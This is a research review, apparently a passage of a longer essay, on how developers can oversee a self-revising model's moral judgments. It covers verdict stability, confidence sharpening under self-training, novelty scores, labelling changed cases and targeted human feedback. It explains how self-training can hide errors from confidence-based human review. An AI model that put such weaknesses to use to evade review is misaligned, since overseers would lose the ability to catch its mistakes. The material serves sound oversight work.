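GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96.1% of posts, the highest rate of the four models. But when the researchers moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions, 39% of its verdicts changed. Confident wording was also misleading, since retelling posts in the third person changed more verdicts than any other rewrite and made the models' explanations slightly more assertive.

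Some of these flips may be reasonable, because changing the narrator can affect how intentional or sympathetic an act seems. The study measures how easily verdicts flip and does not establish which verdicts are wrong.

### A model that became more decisive without judging better

These measurements come from models at a single point in their development, but for a self-revising model it matters more whether doubt remains informative as training continues. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports an experiment at Google DeepMind that bears directly on this.

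They started with Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, and 156 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model extracted each dilemma and wrote its two competing duties as logical statements. A logic program then confirmed that either duty could be fulfilled but not both, which ruled out easy compromises. Combining each dilemma with five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, gave 780 training prompts.

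For each prompt the model wrote eight arguments from the assigned framework. The same model then judged all 28 possible pairs on the quality of the argument, once in each order. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training made the arguments that won more often more likely, with a penalty for length, and the judge changed along with the writer because they were one model. After two passes through the prompts, the researchers compared the trained model with the original:

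| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous cases that flipped when the options changed places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Siding with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picking the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Pairs of arguments left undecided when acting as judge | 33.5% | 47.3% |

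The model became steadier and blunter, but its judgment did not improve on any of the tests meant to measure it. The change in how often it sided with the narrator was too small to matter, and its accuracy on the fables fell by more than chance would probably explain. Each model scored its own hedging and acceptance of the user's framing. When a separate 31-billion-parameter model scored them, hedging fell from 11.2% to 0.6% and acceptance of the user's framing rose from 54.3% to 58.6%. These levels were very different from the self-scored ones, but both changes were in the same direction.

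The last row comes from 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people. Training halved order-dependent flips in the model's own verdicts, but it made the model more sensitive to order as a judge. Its preference depended on order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%, and explicit ties became more common. Accuracy on the pairs that both versions could decide barely changed, from 82.4% to 82.2%. The trained model also described slightly more of the ambiguous cases as ambiguous, 19.1% against 16.0%. A developer could therefore conclude that the model had become more or less confident, depending on the measure.

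Suppose the developer had sent people every ambiguous case on which the verdict changed with the order of the options. This rule would have selected about 97 of the 680 ambiguous cases before training and 45 afterwards, with no sign that the model's judgment had improved. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues themselves warn that consistency checks would hide the risk that the model puts whatever premises a user supplies into confident language.

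Stability was also easy to produce. Putting four randomly chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, reduced the original model's flips from 14.3% to 4.3%. With those examples, the share of replies that accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 81.4%, by the model's own scoring.

The experiment used only one size of model and ran each version of the training once, although two variants of the method both made the model steadier without improving its judgment. No run used a fixed outside judge, so the result may come from rewarding good arguments in general rather than from self-judging. The experiment still shows that self-training can reduce visible doubt without reducing error.

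### What repeated self-training does to confidence

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, followed confidence over more rounds, using questions with known answers. A model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 3,000 trivia questions, trained on its own answers, and repeated the process five times. Its accuracy on a separate exam of 600 multiple-choice questions fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%. The entropy of the answers it generated for training fell by 60%. Among the fifth of exam questions on which it was most confident, the error rate rose from 13.3% to 20.0%. If the same happens with moral verdicts, people who review only low-confidence cases will miss a growing number of mistakes.

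Most of the change was a general sharpening, which affects some selection rules more than others. Suppose a model gives its preferred verdict a probability of 60% on one case and 80% on another, and the developer sends people every case below 65%. Sharpening that squares the odds raises these probabilities to 69% and 94%, so the rule no longer selects the first case. A rule that sends the thousand least confident cases would still rank the first case ahead of the second. Ranking is therefore safer than a fixed threshold, although it still misses errors about which the model has become unusually sure.

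Sumit and colleagues also tested a correction that needs no new labels. In each round, they softened the probabilities until their average entropy matched that of the starting model. In nearly every variant, this worked almost as well as a correction fitted to labels. But the starting model had been badly overconfident, and the researchers had first used labels to correct it. The method also assumes that average entropy should stay constant, whereas a model that has learned something should become more confident.

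Self-training does not have to sharpen a model. If a version answers "wrong" 70% of the time and trains once on a faithful sample of its answers, about 70% of the examples will say "wrong", so on average the training will not push the model either way. In this experiment, the sharpening came mostly from training on each answer twice and partly from a common sampling setting that discards unlikely words. With both removed, entropy stayed flat in the one run that tested this. A self-revising model that keeps only its preferred answers has another source of sharpening. In another single run, keeping the more confident half of the answers made the model more overconfident than keeping a random half.

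Other forms of training have a similar effect. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training on mathematics problems raised the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers alike. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) reversed the damage to calibration by also rewarding the model for stating a confidence that matched its accuracy. That reward requires known correct answers, so for moral cases it would use up some of the human labels that the confidence score was meant to save.

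A precaution that takes less work is to store the baseline version's confidence on every case. If a model once split six to four on a question and now gives the same verdict ten times out of ten, its current confidence is no reason to look again, but the rise in confidence is, unless people have labelled similar cases in the meantime.

### Novelty as distance from past cases

A novelty score does not depend on the model's opinion of itself. The developer turns every case into an embedding, the list of numbers used earlier to remove near-duplicates, and measures how far a new case lies from the closest one that people have judged:

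novelty(x) = smallest distance between e(x) and e(c), over all human-labelled cases c,

where e(x) is the embedding of x. The embedding should come from a separate, unchanging model. Otherwise a case could seem to become more or less familiar merely because the self-revising model had changed.

How distance is measured can make a large difference. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise toxic text by its distance from safe text, without training on any toxic examples. Plain distance from the centre of 10,000 safe texts gave an AUROC of 0.733 against 2,000 toxic ones. Giving more weight to distance in directions in which safe texts vary little raised the AUROC to 0.944. Their full system used nearest neighbours and three embedding models. On one benchmark of offensive language, with the threshold set to catch 95% of the offensive texts, it wrongly flagged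 2.0% of safe ones, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method.

These results on value-laden text are impressive, but they may be weak evidence about moral novelty. The safe examples were mostly instructions and questions for chatbots, while the offensive ones came from collections of abusive posts. The two groups differ in style and purpose as well as values, and a distance score can reflect any of these differences.

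Two examples show why this matters. Suppose people have already judged these cases:

- A woman reads her partner's messages without asking.
- A man turns off his father's computer without asking.

The pool contains a story about a colonist on Mars who secretly plays back her husband's recorded dreams. Its vocabulary is unlike anything in the labelled set, so it will probably rank high for novelty, but the moral question is still whether intimacy gives someone a right to look. A label would check whether the model applies its verdict in a new setting, and would probably teach it little else. The pool also contains a story about a man who turns off his father's chatbot after the chatbot asked him not to. Most of its words are familiar and it is similar to the computer case, so it will probably rank low. Yet its moral question is whether a program's request matters morally, which neither earlier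 label settles.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) makes a similar distinction for images, between a new kind of thing and a familiar kind with unusual features. A classifier trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 mistook an 8 for a 3. The method displayed the nearest examples of a 3 alongside the nearest examples of other digits, and the 8 was closer to the 2s. A developer could likewise show reviewers the past cases nearest to the new one, one that people called wrong and one they called permissible. If the two are about equally close to the new case, the labelled cases give no clear guidance, even when both are nearby.

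The chatbot case illustrates a weakness of nearest-neighbour scores, which treat a case as familiar if it resembles a single earlier one. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) found that using a single nearest neighbour worked best for spotting unfamiliar computer code, but with an AUROC of only 0.739. Resemblance to one past example is a reasonable test for code that repeats standard patterns, but it is less suited to ethics, where one added fact can change the question even if the rest of the case is familiar.

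One possible remedy is to measure distance between short statements of the moral issue instead of between stories. A language model could reduce the Mars story to "may someone inspect a partner's private records without consent?", which would place it close to the messages case. The chatbot story might become "does a machine's request not to be turned off carry moral weight?", which would be far from both earlier cases. But a model that gives no weight to the chatbot's request may summarise the story as "may someone turn off a relative's device?", which leaves out the new question. Having a different model write the summaries would reduce this risk, provided that it does not make the same omission.

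## When does judging only the changed cases cost less than a random sample?

A developer who has found the changed cases can use them to estimate how far the new version has moved towards or away from human judgment. When verdicts are yes-or-no, human labels on the unchanged cases add nothing to this estimate. Judging only the changed cases can therefore cost far less than judging a random sample, provided that churn is low and the developer wants to know the change in agreement rather than the level of agreement.

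### Why the unchanged cases cancel out

A version's *agreement* is the share of cases in the pool on which it gives the same verdict as people. We assume for now that every case has one settled human label. When both versions give the same verdict on a case, either both match the label or neither does, so the case doesn't affect the difference in their agreement. When they give different verdicts and only two verdicts are possible, exactly one of them matches the label.

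Write c for the churn, w for the share of changed cases where people side with the new verdict, and l for the share where they side with the old one. Then

change in agreement = c × (w − l).

In the pool of a million cases, churn was 2%. If people prefer the old verdict in 60% of the changed cases and the new one in 40%, the change in the AI's rate of agreement with people is 0.02 × (0.40 − 0.60) = −0.004, a fall of 0.4 percentage points. The new version would lose people's agreement on 12,000 cases and gain it on 8,000.

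The formula still works if the model can give a third verdict, such as declining to answer. People may then reject both versions' verdicts on a changed case, and that case counts towards neither w nor l.

### The cost of equal precision

People cannot read all 20,000 changed cases, so the developer draws 400 of them at random. The draw has to be random because the cases with the largest departure scores may divide people differently from the rest. With n labels, the standard error of the estimated change is

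c × √((1 − (w − l)²) / n) = 0.02 × √(0.96 / 400) ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1 percentage points. A fall of 0.4 points stands out clearly from an error of that size.

Now suppose people judge 400 cases drawn from the whole pool. Only about eight of them will be changed cases, and the standard error is

√((c − c²(w − l)²) / n) ≈ √(0.02 / 400) ≈ 0.007,

or about 0.7 points, which is larger than the fall itself. Reducing it to the 0.1 points of the first method would take about 20,800 random labels. A sample that large contains about 416 changed cases, roughly the number people judged in the first method. The other 20,400 labels tell the developer nothing about the difference between the versions.

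Judging only the changed cases saves money because the two versions' answers are enough to identify those uninformative cases before anyone reads them. At 2% churn, both versions have to answer about 20,000 cases to produce 400 changed ones. If each version answers every case ten times at a tenth of a cent per answer, the computing costs $400. Human labels for the 400 changed cases, at $1 each, bring the total to $800, compared with $20,800 for the random sample's labels alone.

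This calculation assumes that both versions are compared on the same random sample, as Kaplan did and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. If the developer tested each version on its own random sample of 400 cases, and each agreed with people about 93% of the time, the standard error would be about 1.8 points instead of 0.7.

The advantage shrinks as churn grows. Here people still prefer the old verdict in 60% of changed cases:

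| Churn | Standard error, 400 changed cases | Standard error, 400 random cases | Random labels needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 points | 0.50 points | 41,650 |
| 2% | 0.10 points | 0.71 points | 20,800 |
| 10% | 0.49 points | 1.58 points | 4,150 |
| 50% | 2.45 points | 3.50 points | 820 |

At 50% churn, judging only the changed cases saves about half the labels, so the developer may prefer a random sample, which also measures each version's overall agreement. Churn between unrelated models can be fairly high. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that on many tests the variance of the difference between two models is close to p(1 − p), where p is the share of questions one of them gets right. For yes-or-no verdicts, that variance is almost equal to the churn. If moral verdicts followed the same pattern, two models that each agreed with people 93% of the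 time would differ on about 6.5% of cases, and the saving would be about 16-fold instead of 52-fold. Successive versions of one model may differ less, and the developer can measure their churn before paying for any labels.

### The same improvement at two prices

Engineers compared models this way well before chatbots. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), written largely at Google, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues report that practitioners often ran two classifiers on a billion unlabelled examples and collected labels only where the predictions differed. The paper's main example shows how strongly the cost of labelling depends on churn, the share of predictions that differ between the two classifiers.

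Classifier A is right 90% of the time and classifier B 91%. In the best case, B keeps all of A's correct answers and fixes errors on another 1% of examples. The two then disagree on 1% of examples (the churn), B is right on all of them, and 10 labels are enough to show the improvement. In the worst case, B fixes 10% of examples and breaks 9%. Churn is then 19%, B is right on only 10 of every 19 examples where the two disagree, and showing the same one-point gain takes almost 1,000 labels.

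Even that figure is optimistic, because 1,000 differences give the developer only about an even chance of confirming the gain. B needs to win at least 527 of them to pass the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and it is expected to win 526. A 95% chance would take about 3,900 labels.

A fixed set of labelled examples can easily contain too few on which the old and new classifiers disagree. Cormier and colleagues describe a change that affects 0.1% of predictions. A test set of 10,000 examples would include about 10 changed predictions, and the new classifier would have to be right on at least 9 of them to show that it is better. Testing many candidate versions on the same set also makes it likely that one will look better by luck. A large unlabelled pool can supply new disagreements for every comparison.

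Chance flips, like unnecessary changes, increase the number of cases people must judge. They cancel out on average, so they don't bias the estimate. If chance flips add another 2% to the 2% churn in the example, the expected fall is still 0.4 points, but it is spread over twice as many changed cases. People would then have to judge about 1,650 changed cases instead of 400 for the same precision.

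Noise on this scale is realistic, since the Claude models mentioned earlier changed 1.2 to 2.5% of their answers to repeated moral prompts. When Wang compared two training runs from the same starting model on a software engineering test, variation in the models' answers caused about six times as much noise as the choice of questions. Collecting several answers per case and comparing the majority verdicts removes many of the chance flips, and it takes computing time rather than human labels.

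The developer can also train the new version to stay closer to the old one. Cormier and colleagues did this by mixing the old classifier's predictions into the training labels. Churn fell in all nine of their tests, usually by about 20%. In one test it fell by 30%, and the chance that 100 labelled differences would confirm the improvement rose from 42% to 87%. But giving the old predictions a lot of weight makes a model slower to adopt good changes. A self-revising model trained this way would need fewer labels to check, but it might keep more of its old moral errors.

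### Active comparison and model selection

*Active Comparison of Prediction Models* (Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, 2012) derives the sampling rule most likely to reveal which of two models makes fewer errors, given a fixed number of labels. For yes-or-no predictions, if the developer has no idea which label is more likely, the rule is to sample at random from the cases where the models differ. The number of labels required then falls in proportion to churn, as in the calculation above.

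The researchers tested the method on several tasks, including choosing between spam filters trained on older and newer data, which resembles comparing successive versions. When choosing between two models, the method needed 70 to 90% fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy. It did not produce extra false alarms when the two models were equally good.

Later work mostly deals with a harder problem, *active model selection*, which means finding the best of many candidate models with few labels. In *All models are wrong, some are useful* by Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), each candidate starts with an equal probability of being the best. The method chooses the case whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, then raises the probability of every model that judged that case correctly. Across 18 collections of models, it found the best one with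 up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest competing method. The exception was Drift, a dataset in which conditions had changed greatly since the models were trained. There, the method needed 8 to 24% more labels than the strongest competitor to find a nearly best model, and random sampling was a strong choice.

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduced CODA, a method that draws more information from the candidate models' agreement. CODA treats their combined opinion as a provisional answer key and uses it to estimate which kinds of mistake each model makes. It then requests the labels that should help most in identifying the best model, and corrects its estimates as they arrive. Across 26 tasks, it needed fewer than 25 labels more than half the time to find a model within one percentage point of the best, and fewer than 100 labels more than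 80% of the time. It beat all the earlier methods on 18 of the tasks.

One of CODA's failures was on the task closest to moral judgment, recognising toxic comments. Kay and colleagues added up how far each method's chosen model fell short of the best one over the first 100 labels. CODA's total shortfall was 2.3 times that of random sampling on the toxicity task and 6.1 times on a language task called CoLA. Both datasets had far more examples of one answer than of the other, and some of the models were heavily biased towards one answer. On CoLA, CODA eventually chose a model that gave the same answer to everything. Moral case pools can be unbalanced too, for example if most of the acts in them are plainly permissible. Versions of a self-revising model may also share errors, which would make the provisional answer key less reliable.

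Language models often answer in free text, and their answers may differ in wording but not in substance. In *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) therefore chose questions on which the leading candidates gave the least similar answers. On 23 datasets, their method needed 15 to 82% fewer labels to find the best model than the strongest competing method. The labels were reference answers to tasks such as translation and mathematics, not human preferences. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) used human judges in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*. They ranked prompts by how likely each was to separate two models, and people declared up to 54% fewer ties on the top fifth than on a random sample.

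All these methods reduce the number of labels needed to tell which model is better. When two versions give yes-or-no verdicts, labeling a random sample of the changed cases already achieves most of that reduction. It also estimates the size of the change, which a developer tracking drift needs. A method that only picks the better model may not provide that estimate.

### What labels on changed cases cannot tell the developer

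Labels on the changed cases measure the change in agreement, but not its overall level. A fall of 0.4 points could take the model from 93% agreement to 92.6%, or from 60% to 59.6%. In the example, the old version agreed with people on 60% of the changed cases, but those cases are only 2% of the pool, so from these labels alone its overall agreement could be anywhere from 1.2% to 99.2%. Estimating that level also requires labels from the rest of the pool, and *Active Testing* (2021) treats it as a separate problem with its own sampling rules.

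The formula also judges both versions by the same human labels, so it leaves out any change in people's own views. Suppose the baseline version agreed with people on 93% of cases two years ago, and people have since changed their minds about how to treat animals. The total change in agreement has two parts:

total change = (new version − old version, both by today's labels) + (old version by today's labels − old version by earlier labels).

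Labels on changed cases measure how much the AI's revisions affected its agreement with people. Changes in people's own views also affect agreement, but that effect may come mostly from cases where both versions give the same verdict, so measuring it takes new labels on those cases too. If people's new views had lowered the old version's agreement by 3 points, the total fall would be 3.4 points, but the changed cases would show only the 0.4 points due to the revisions.

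### Graded verdicts

The exact cancellation depends on unchanged verdicts being identical. If a verdict is a degree, such as the probability that the model calls an act wrong, almost every case will have moved at least slightly. Let a be the old degree, b the new one and y the share of people who call the act wrong. If the developer measures error by squared distance from people, the change in error on one case is

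(b − y)² − (a − y)² = (b − a) × (a + b − 2y).

In the earlier nurse example, the model's share of answers calling the lie "wrong" fell from 0.9 to 0.3. If 70% of people call the lie wrong, the model's squared error rises by 0.12. In the wallet example, the share fell from 1.0 to 0.6. If 80% of people call keeping the wallet wrong, the error does not change, because 1.0 and 0.6 are equally far from 0.8.

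Small movements can matter if there are enough of them. Moving a case from 0.50 to 0.52 when people are at 0.80 reduces its error by about 0.012. If all 980,000 cases with unchanged verdicts improved by that much, their combined gain would be nearly five times the loss from 20,000 cases like the nurse's. A developer who looked only at flipped verdicts would wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

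Sawade and colleagues solve this by giving every changed case a chance of selection proportional to the gap between versions or to its square. The developer then divides each result by the case's chance of selection, so that large changes do not count too heavily. In their tests with numerical predictions, this method also made most of the labels unnecessary. Kaplan points out that if an AI judge assigns the degrees, a constant bias in its ratings cancels out of the gap between versions. The bias does not cancel out of the squared distance from people's judgments, so the developer would still have to check the judge's scale against human ratings.

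Unchanged verdicts can matter even more when a developer lets the model decide the cases it is surest about and sends the rest to people. Two versions may call the same two acts permissible, with one version surer about the first act and the other surer about the second. If people call only the first act wrong, the version that was less sure about it is safer to use, because it is more likely to send that act to people.

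Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, measured the effect in 108 comparisons of simple classifiers. Labelling every case where any of the classifiers disagreed, about 21% of the pool on average, was always enough to identify the most accurate one, but never enough to identify the best on a score that penalises confident errors more heavily. For that score, even the smallest sufficient set of labels, chosen with hindsight, averaged more than half the pool. Kuboyama required enough labels that the remaining ones could not change the winner. A developer who accepts an estimate with a standard error could use fewer labels.

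### Divided opinion

When people disagree about a case, the developer has to choose how to measure the model's agreement with them. The developer can count the majority's verdict as the human label, or measure how often the model agrees with a randomly chosen person. Unchanged yes-or-no verdicts cancel out under both measures, but the two measures can give opposite results on the changed cases.

Suppose that 55% of people prefer the old verdict on 60% of the changed cases, and 95% prefer the new one on the other 40%. If we score each case by its majority, the new version loses 60% of the changed cases and wins 40%, so at 2% churn its agreement with the majority falls by 0.4 points. If we instead score by expected agreement with a randomly chosen person, each case in the first group is a loss of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, and each case in the second is a gain of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The average across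 all changed cases is a gain of 0.30, so this agreement rises by 0.6 points.

The choice of measure also affects how to distribute labels across cases. For measuring agreement with a random person, one label per case is enough, and 400 people each judging a different case give a more precise estimate than four people judging each of 100 cases. Finding the majority verdict takes several labels per case, and many more when people split 55 to 45. Careless labels add noise under either measure.

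## Does training on targeted human feedback work better than training on random feedback?

A few labels on changed cases can show whether a new version has moved away from people's judgments. The developer will also want to train on those labels to bring the model back in line, but the labels that reveal errors are not always the best ones for retraining.

Suppose the new version misreads a sentence about the owner of a lost wallet and so judges that keeping the wallet is permissible. A human label would expose the mistake, but training on it may correct only that verdict. In another case, the model rightly judges a nurse's lie to be wrong, but only 55% of the time. A human label there would reveal no error, yet training on it could make hundreds of similar verdicts more reliable. If ten labels show that the model has become too lenient in end-of-life cases, the developer may do better to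 collect and train on labels for 200 varied end-of-life cases than to train on those ten.

Most experiments on targeted training use *preference pairs* instead of moral verdicts. A person or an AI judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers can use these choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts what people would prefer and scores the main model's answers. Or they can train the main model directly on the pairs, usually with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

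Choosing pairs by uncertainty can keep a model from improving. Li and Yan (2025) show this in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, using an example with three possible answers to one question. In a moral version of their example, a nurse asks what to tell a dying patient. The best answer, worth 1, is to find out how much the patient wants to know. Lying and announcing the prognosis unasked are each worth 0. The selection algorithm favours answers whose value is uncertain relative to a reference, which here is mostly the best answer. It therefore keeps generating the two worse answers and asking people to compare them with each other. Those labels contain no information about the best answer, so the uncertainty remains.

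Li and Yan prove that the algorithm has at least a 16% chance of staying well short of the best result for e^(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is the range of possible rewards and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If R/β is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. To avoid this, they compare an answer from the previous version with one from the current version, much as a developer does when looking for changed cases. The proof covers only a fixed set of answers to a single question.

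### A tenfold saving with simulated people

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. For each prompt the model wrote 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. The reward model included an ensemble of 100 small networks, each of which scored the answers separately. If network z gives answers y and y′ the scores r_z(y) and r_z(y′), it predicts that y will win with probability

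p_z = e^(r_z(y)) / (e^(r_z(y)) + e^(r_z(y′))).

The algorithm selects for labelling the pair whose p_z varies most across the ensemble. Like BALD, the selection rule described earlier, it favours pairs on which the networks disagree over pairs for which they all predict a probability near 50%. In one example, the task was to classify a remark about water in food as positive or negative. The algorithm picked the answers "positive" and "Neutral". The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the model would learn almost nothing from a choice between those.

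With fewer than 20,000 labels, this algorithm matched a model trained offline on 200,000. In offline training, Asghari and colleagues collected all the labels on the original model's answers before training the main model. The new algorithm's main differences were that it updated the reward model and the main model after every 64 labels and selected which pairs of answers to label. To separate these effects, the researchers also tested a version that updated just as often but picked two of the 16 answers at random. They conclude that frequent updating and selection each brought large gains, but they give a number only for the two combined. For a developer who already updates the model frequently, selection should therefore save less than nine tenths of the labels. The researchers also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but they got that figure by extending their curves far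 beyond the 200,000 labels they collected.

In the experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices supplied every label and judged the final answers in place of human participants. Its judgments reflected a single set of preferences plus some random variation, whereas people disagree about moral questions because they hold different values.

The algorithm also chose only which answers to compare. It went through the prompts in random order and collected one label on each, and the researchers leave the choice of prompts to future work. A yes-or-no moral question has only one possible pair of answers, "wrong" and "permissible", so there would be no other pair to choose. A developer could use the same variance to rank moral cases, but the experiment did not test that.

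### Where random selection did as well

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, did select prompts as well as answers. Their rule first keeps the prompts on which the model's answers have the highest entropy. From those prompts it then takes the pairs with the largest gap in *implicit reward*, which measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)].

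The rule therefore looks for prompts on which the model is unsure, and for pairs of answers that training has already pushed far apart.

Targeted selection brought no consistent gain over random selection when the researchers trained four models with about 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using AI judges that ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5. They measured how often each judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of its starting version. On prompts about harmful requests, with GPT-5-mini as judge, random selection did better in all three models tested. The gap was largest for Qwen3-1.7B, which won 85% of comparisons after random selection and 66% after targeted selection.

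Targeted selection also took about 20 times as long, with each cycle of selection and training taking 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time is a less serious objection than the lack of a gain, because it matters less when people supply the labels. If the chip costs $3 an hour, the extra three minutes cost about 14 cents, less than the $1 assumed earlier for one human label.

Targeted selection sometimes protected a model from collapse. With two of the judges, Gemma-2B's average accuracy on general tests fell by 10 and 12 percentage points after random selection but hardly changed after targeted selection. Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar contrast with the weakest judge. Each average covers only three runs, and the results after random selection varied so widely that one or two collapsed runs probably account for most of the difference. A few human labels would have immediately exposed one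 collapse, in which Gemma-2B gave empty answers to all 16 sample prompts while its win rate with the AI judge was above 70%.

### Dividing the labels between people and AI

A developer can also let an AI label everything and ask people to check only the labels that look wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, did this with pairs of chatbot answers and pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4o labelled every pair, and a reward model learned from those labels. The researchers then calculated a margin for each pair:

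margin = score of the answer GPT-4o preferred − score of the other answer.

Suppose GPT-4o usually prefers answers that warn the user of a danger, but in one pair it preferred the answer without a warning. The reward model has learned the usual pattern, so it will probably give this pair a negative margin. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative margins and sends the next group to people. It keeps the AI's labels where the margin is high and drops many of those in between. It then adds each human label to the next training set four times, trains a new reward model on that set, and repeats the process.

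Human labels covered 6% of the chatbot pairs. On separate pairs, the reward model matched the human labels 89.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. For summaries, human labels on 7% of pairs raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of randomly chosen human labels produced much smaller gains.

However, selection alone explains little of the improvement. In a separate test that started with labels from the smaller GPT-4o mini, the researchers removed parts of the method and measured agreement after five rounds:

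| Method | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, AI labels only | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Five rounds without human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, no repetition or filtering | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Targeted labels barely helped until the researchers repeated them and filtered the AI's labels. The random baseline appears to have used neither step, since it is described only as a mix of random human labels and the AI's labels. Random labels might have done much better with the same treatment.

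Some of the "human" labels had also been changed by a model. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues believed that many of the original labels were mistakes, so they trained a reward model on all of them and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels on chatbot answers and 20% of those on summaries. Models trained on the altered labels performed better, which suggests that many of the originals were mistakes. But the experiment then tested whether one reward model could find errors according to labels that another reward model had altered. Reversing moral judgments in this way would be risky, because a judgment that breaks the usual pattern may reflect a minority view or a fact that other people overlooked.

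*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a self-revising model, since the model labelled much of its own training data over four rounds. In each round, it answered every problem in a batch eight times, and its most common answer became the preferred one. An outside judge, GPT-5, which had the correct answers, checked 300 pairs of answers per round. These came from problems on which the model's answers varied widely, and from some on which its answers agreed but which were unlike those the judge had already confirmed. The model's own choices served as labels for most of the other problems.

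This table shows accuracy after four rounds. The first two columns of results differ only in how the researchers chose the pairs for GPT-5, while the last also includes the model's own labels and new problems that it wrote:

| Model and subject | Random | Selected by uncertainty | Full CoAct method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, school maths | 34.6% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama3-8B, competition maths | 12.1% | 13.1% | 14.5% |
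| Llama3-8B, physics | 9.6% | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, school maths | 93.6% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, competition maths | 70.9% | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, physics | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

Selection by uncertainty beat random selection in five of the six comparisons. The researchers suggest that selection matters less for stronger models. It made little difference for Qwen on school maths, where the model was right 88% of the time before training. But Qwen also had the largest gain in the table, 8 points in physics. Room for improvement may therefore matter more than a model's general strength.

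CoAct also shows that a method can be good at finding mistakes but do little to correct them. Among Llama's consistent answers, those to the least familiar problems were wrong 83 to 87% of the time, so the method was very good at finding confident mistakes. Yet when the model trained only on labels chosen by CoAct's selection rule, its accuracy was 36.4% in school maths, 2 points higher than with random selection, and 13.5% in physics, 4 points higher. In competition maths, where the rule found mistakes most reliably, accuracy was 12.0%, no better than with random selection. One possible reason is that when all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, choosing between two of them does not show the model a right one.

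The researchers also give a formula for how much AI labels can add to human ones. Write N_H for the number of human labels, N_AI for the number of AI labels, and ε for the share of AI labels that are wrong. A model's shortfall is the distance between its performance and the best possible. Then

shortfall with human labels only / shortfall with both ≥ √(1 + N_AI × (1 − 2ε)² / N_H).

With 300 human labels and 3,000 AI labels, a fifth of them wrong, the ratio is √4.6, or about 2.1, so adding the AI labels cuts the shortfall by more than half. But the proof assumes that the human labels have no errors and that every AI label is equally likely to be wrong. With moral drift, the AI's labels might be nearly all correct on theft but mostly wrong on end-of-life care, and adding more would then reinforce the mistake.

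A developer can choose who judges the cases as well as which cases they judge. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), some methods send each comparison to the annotators whose expertise should improve the reward model most. But ethics has no agreed measure of expertise, and always asking the same few people could train the model on their views instead of the public's.

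### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the different baselines. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against offline training. Oh and colleagues compared targeted and random selection in models that were both updated as feedback came in, so their comparison leaves out the gain from frequent updating.

The use of the labels matters too. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested several selection rules on the same 60,000 or so prompts. Thirty open models supplied the answers, each rule picked one pair per prompt, and an AI judge labelled it. The researchers then used each set of labels both to train a main model directly with DPO and to train a separate reward model. These are the gains in test scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

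| Rule for choosing the pair | Main model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that might each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for the main model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. Choosing the most uncertain pair, which resembles Asghari and colleagues' rule, was clearly worse than random for training the main model but about as good for the reward model. Choosing pairs with a large gap between the two answers worked best for both. With that rule, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs trained a better main model than 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues explain that pairing a good answer with a poor one gives the model a clear training signal, while two similar answers give a weak one.

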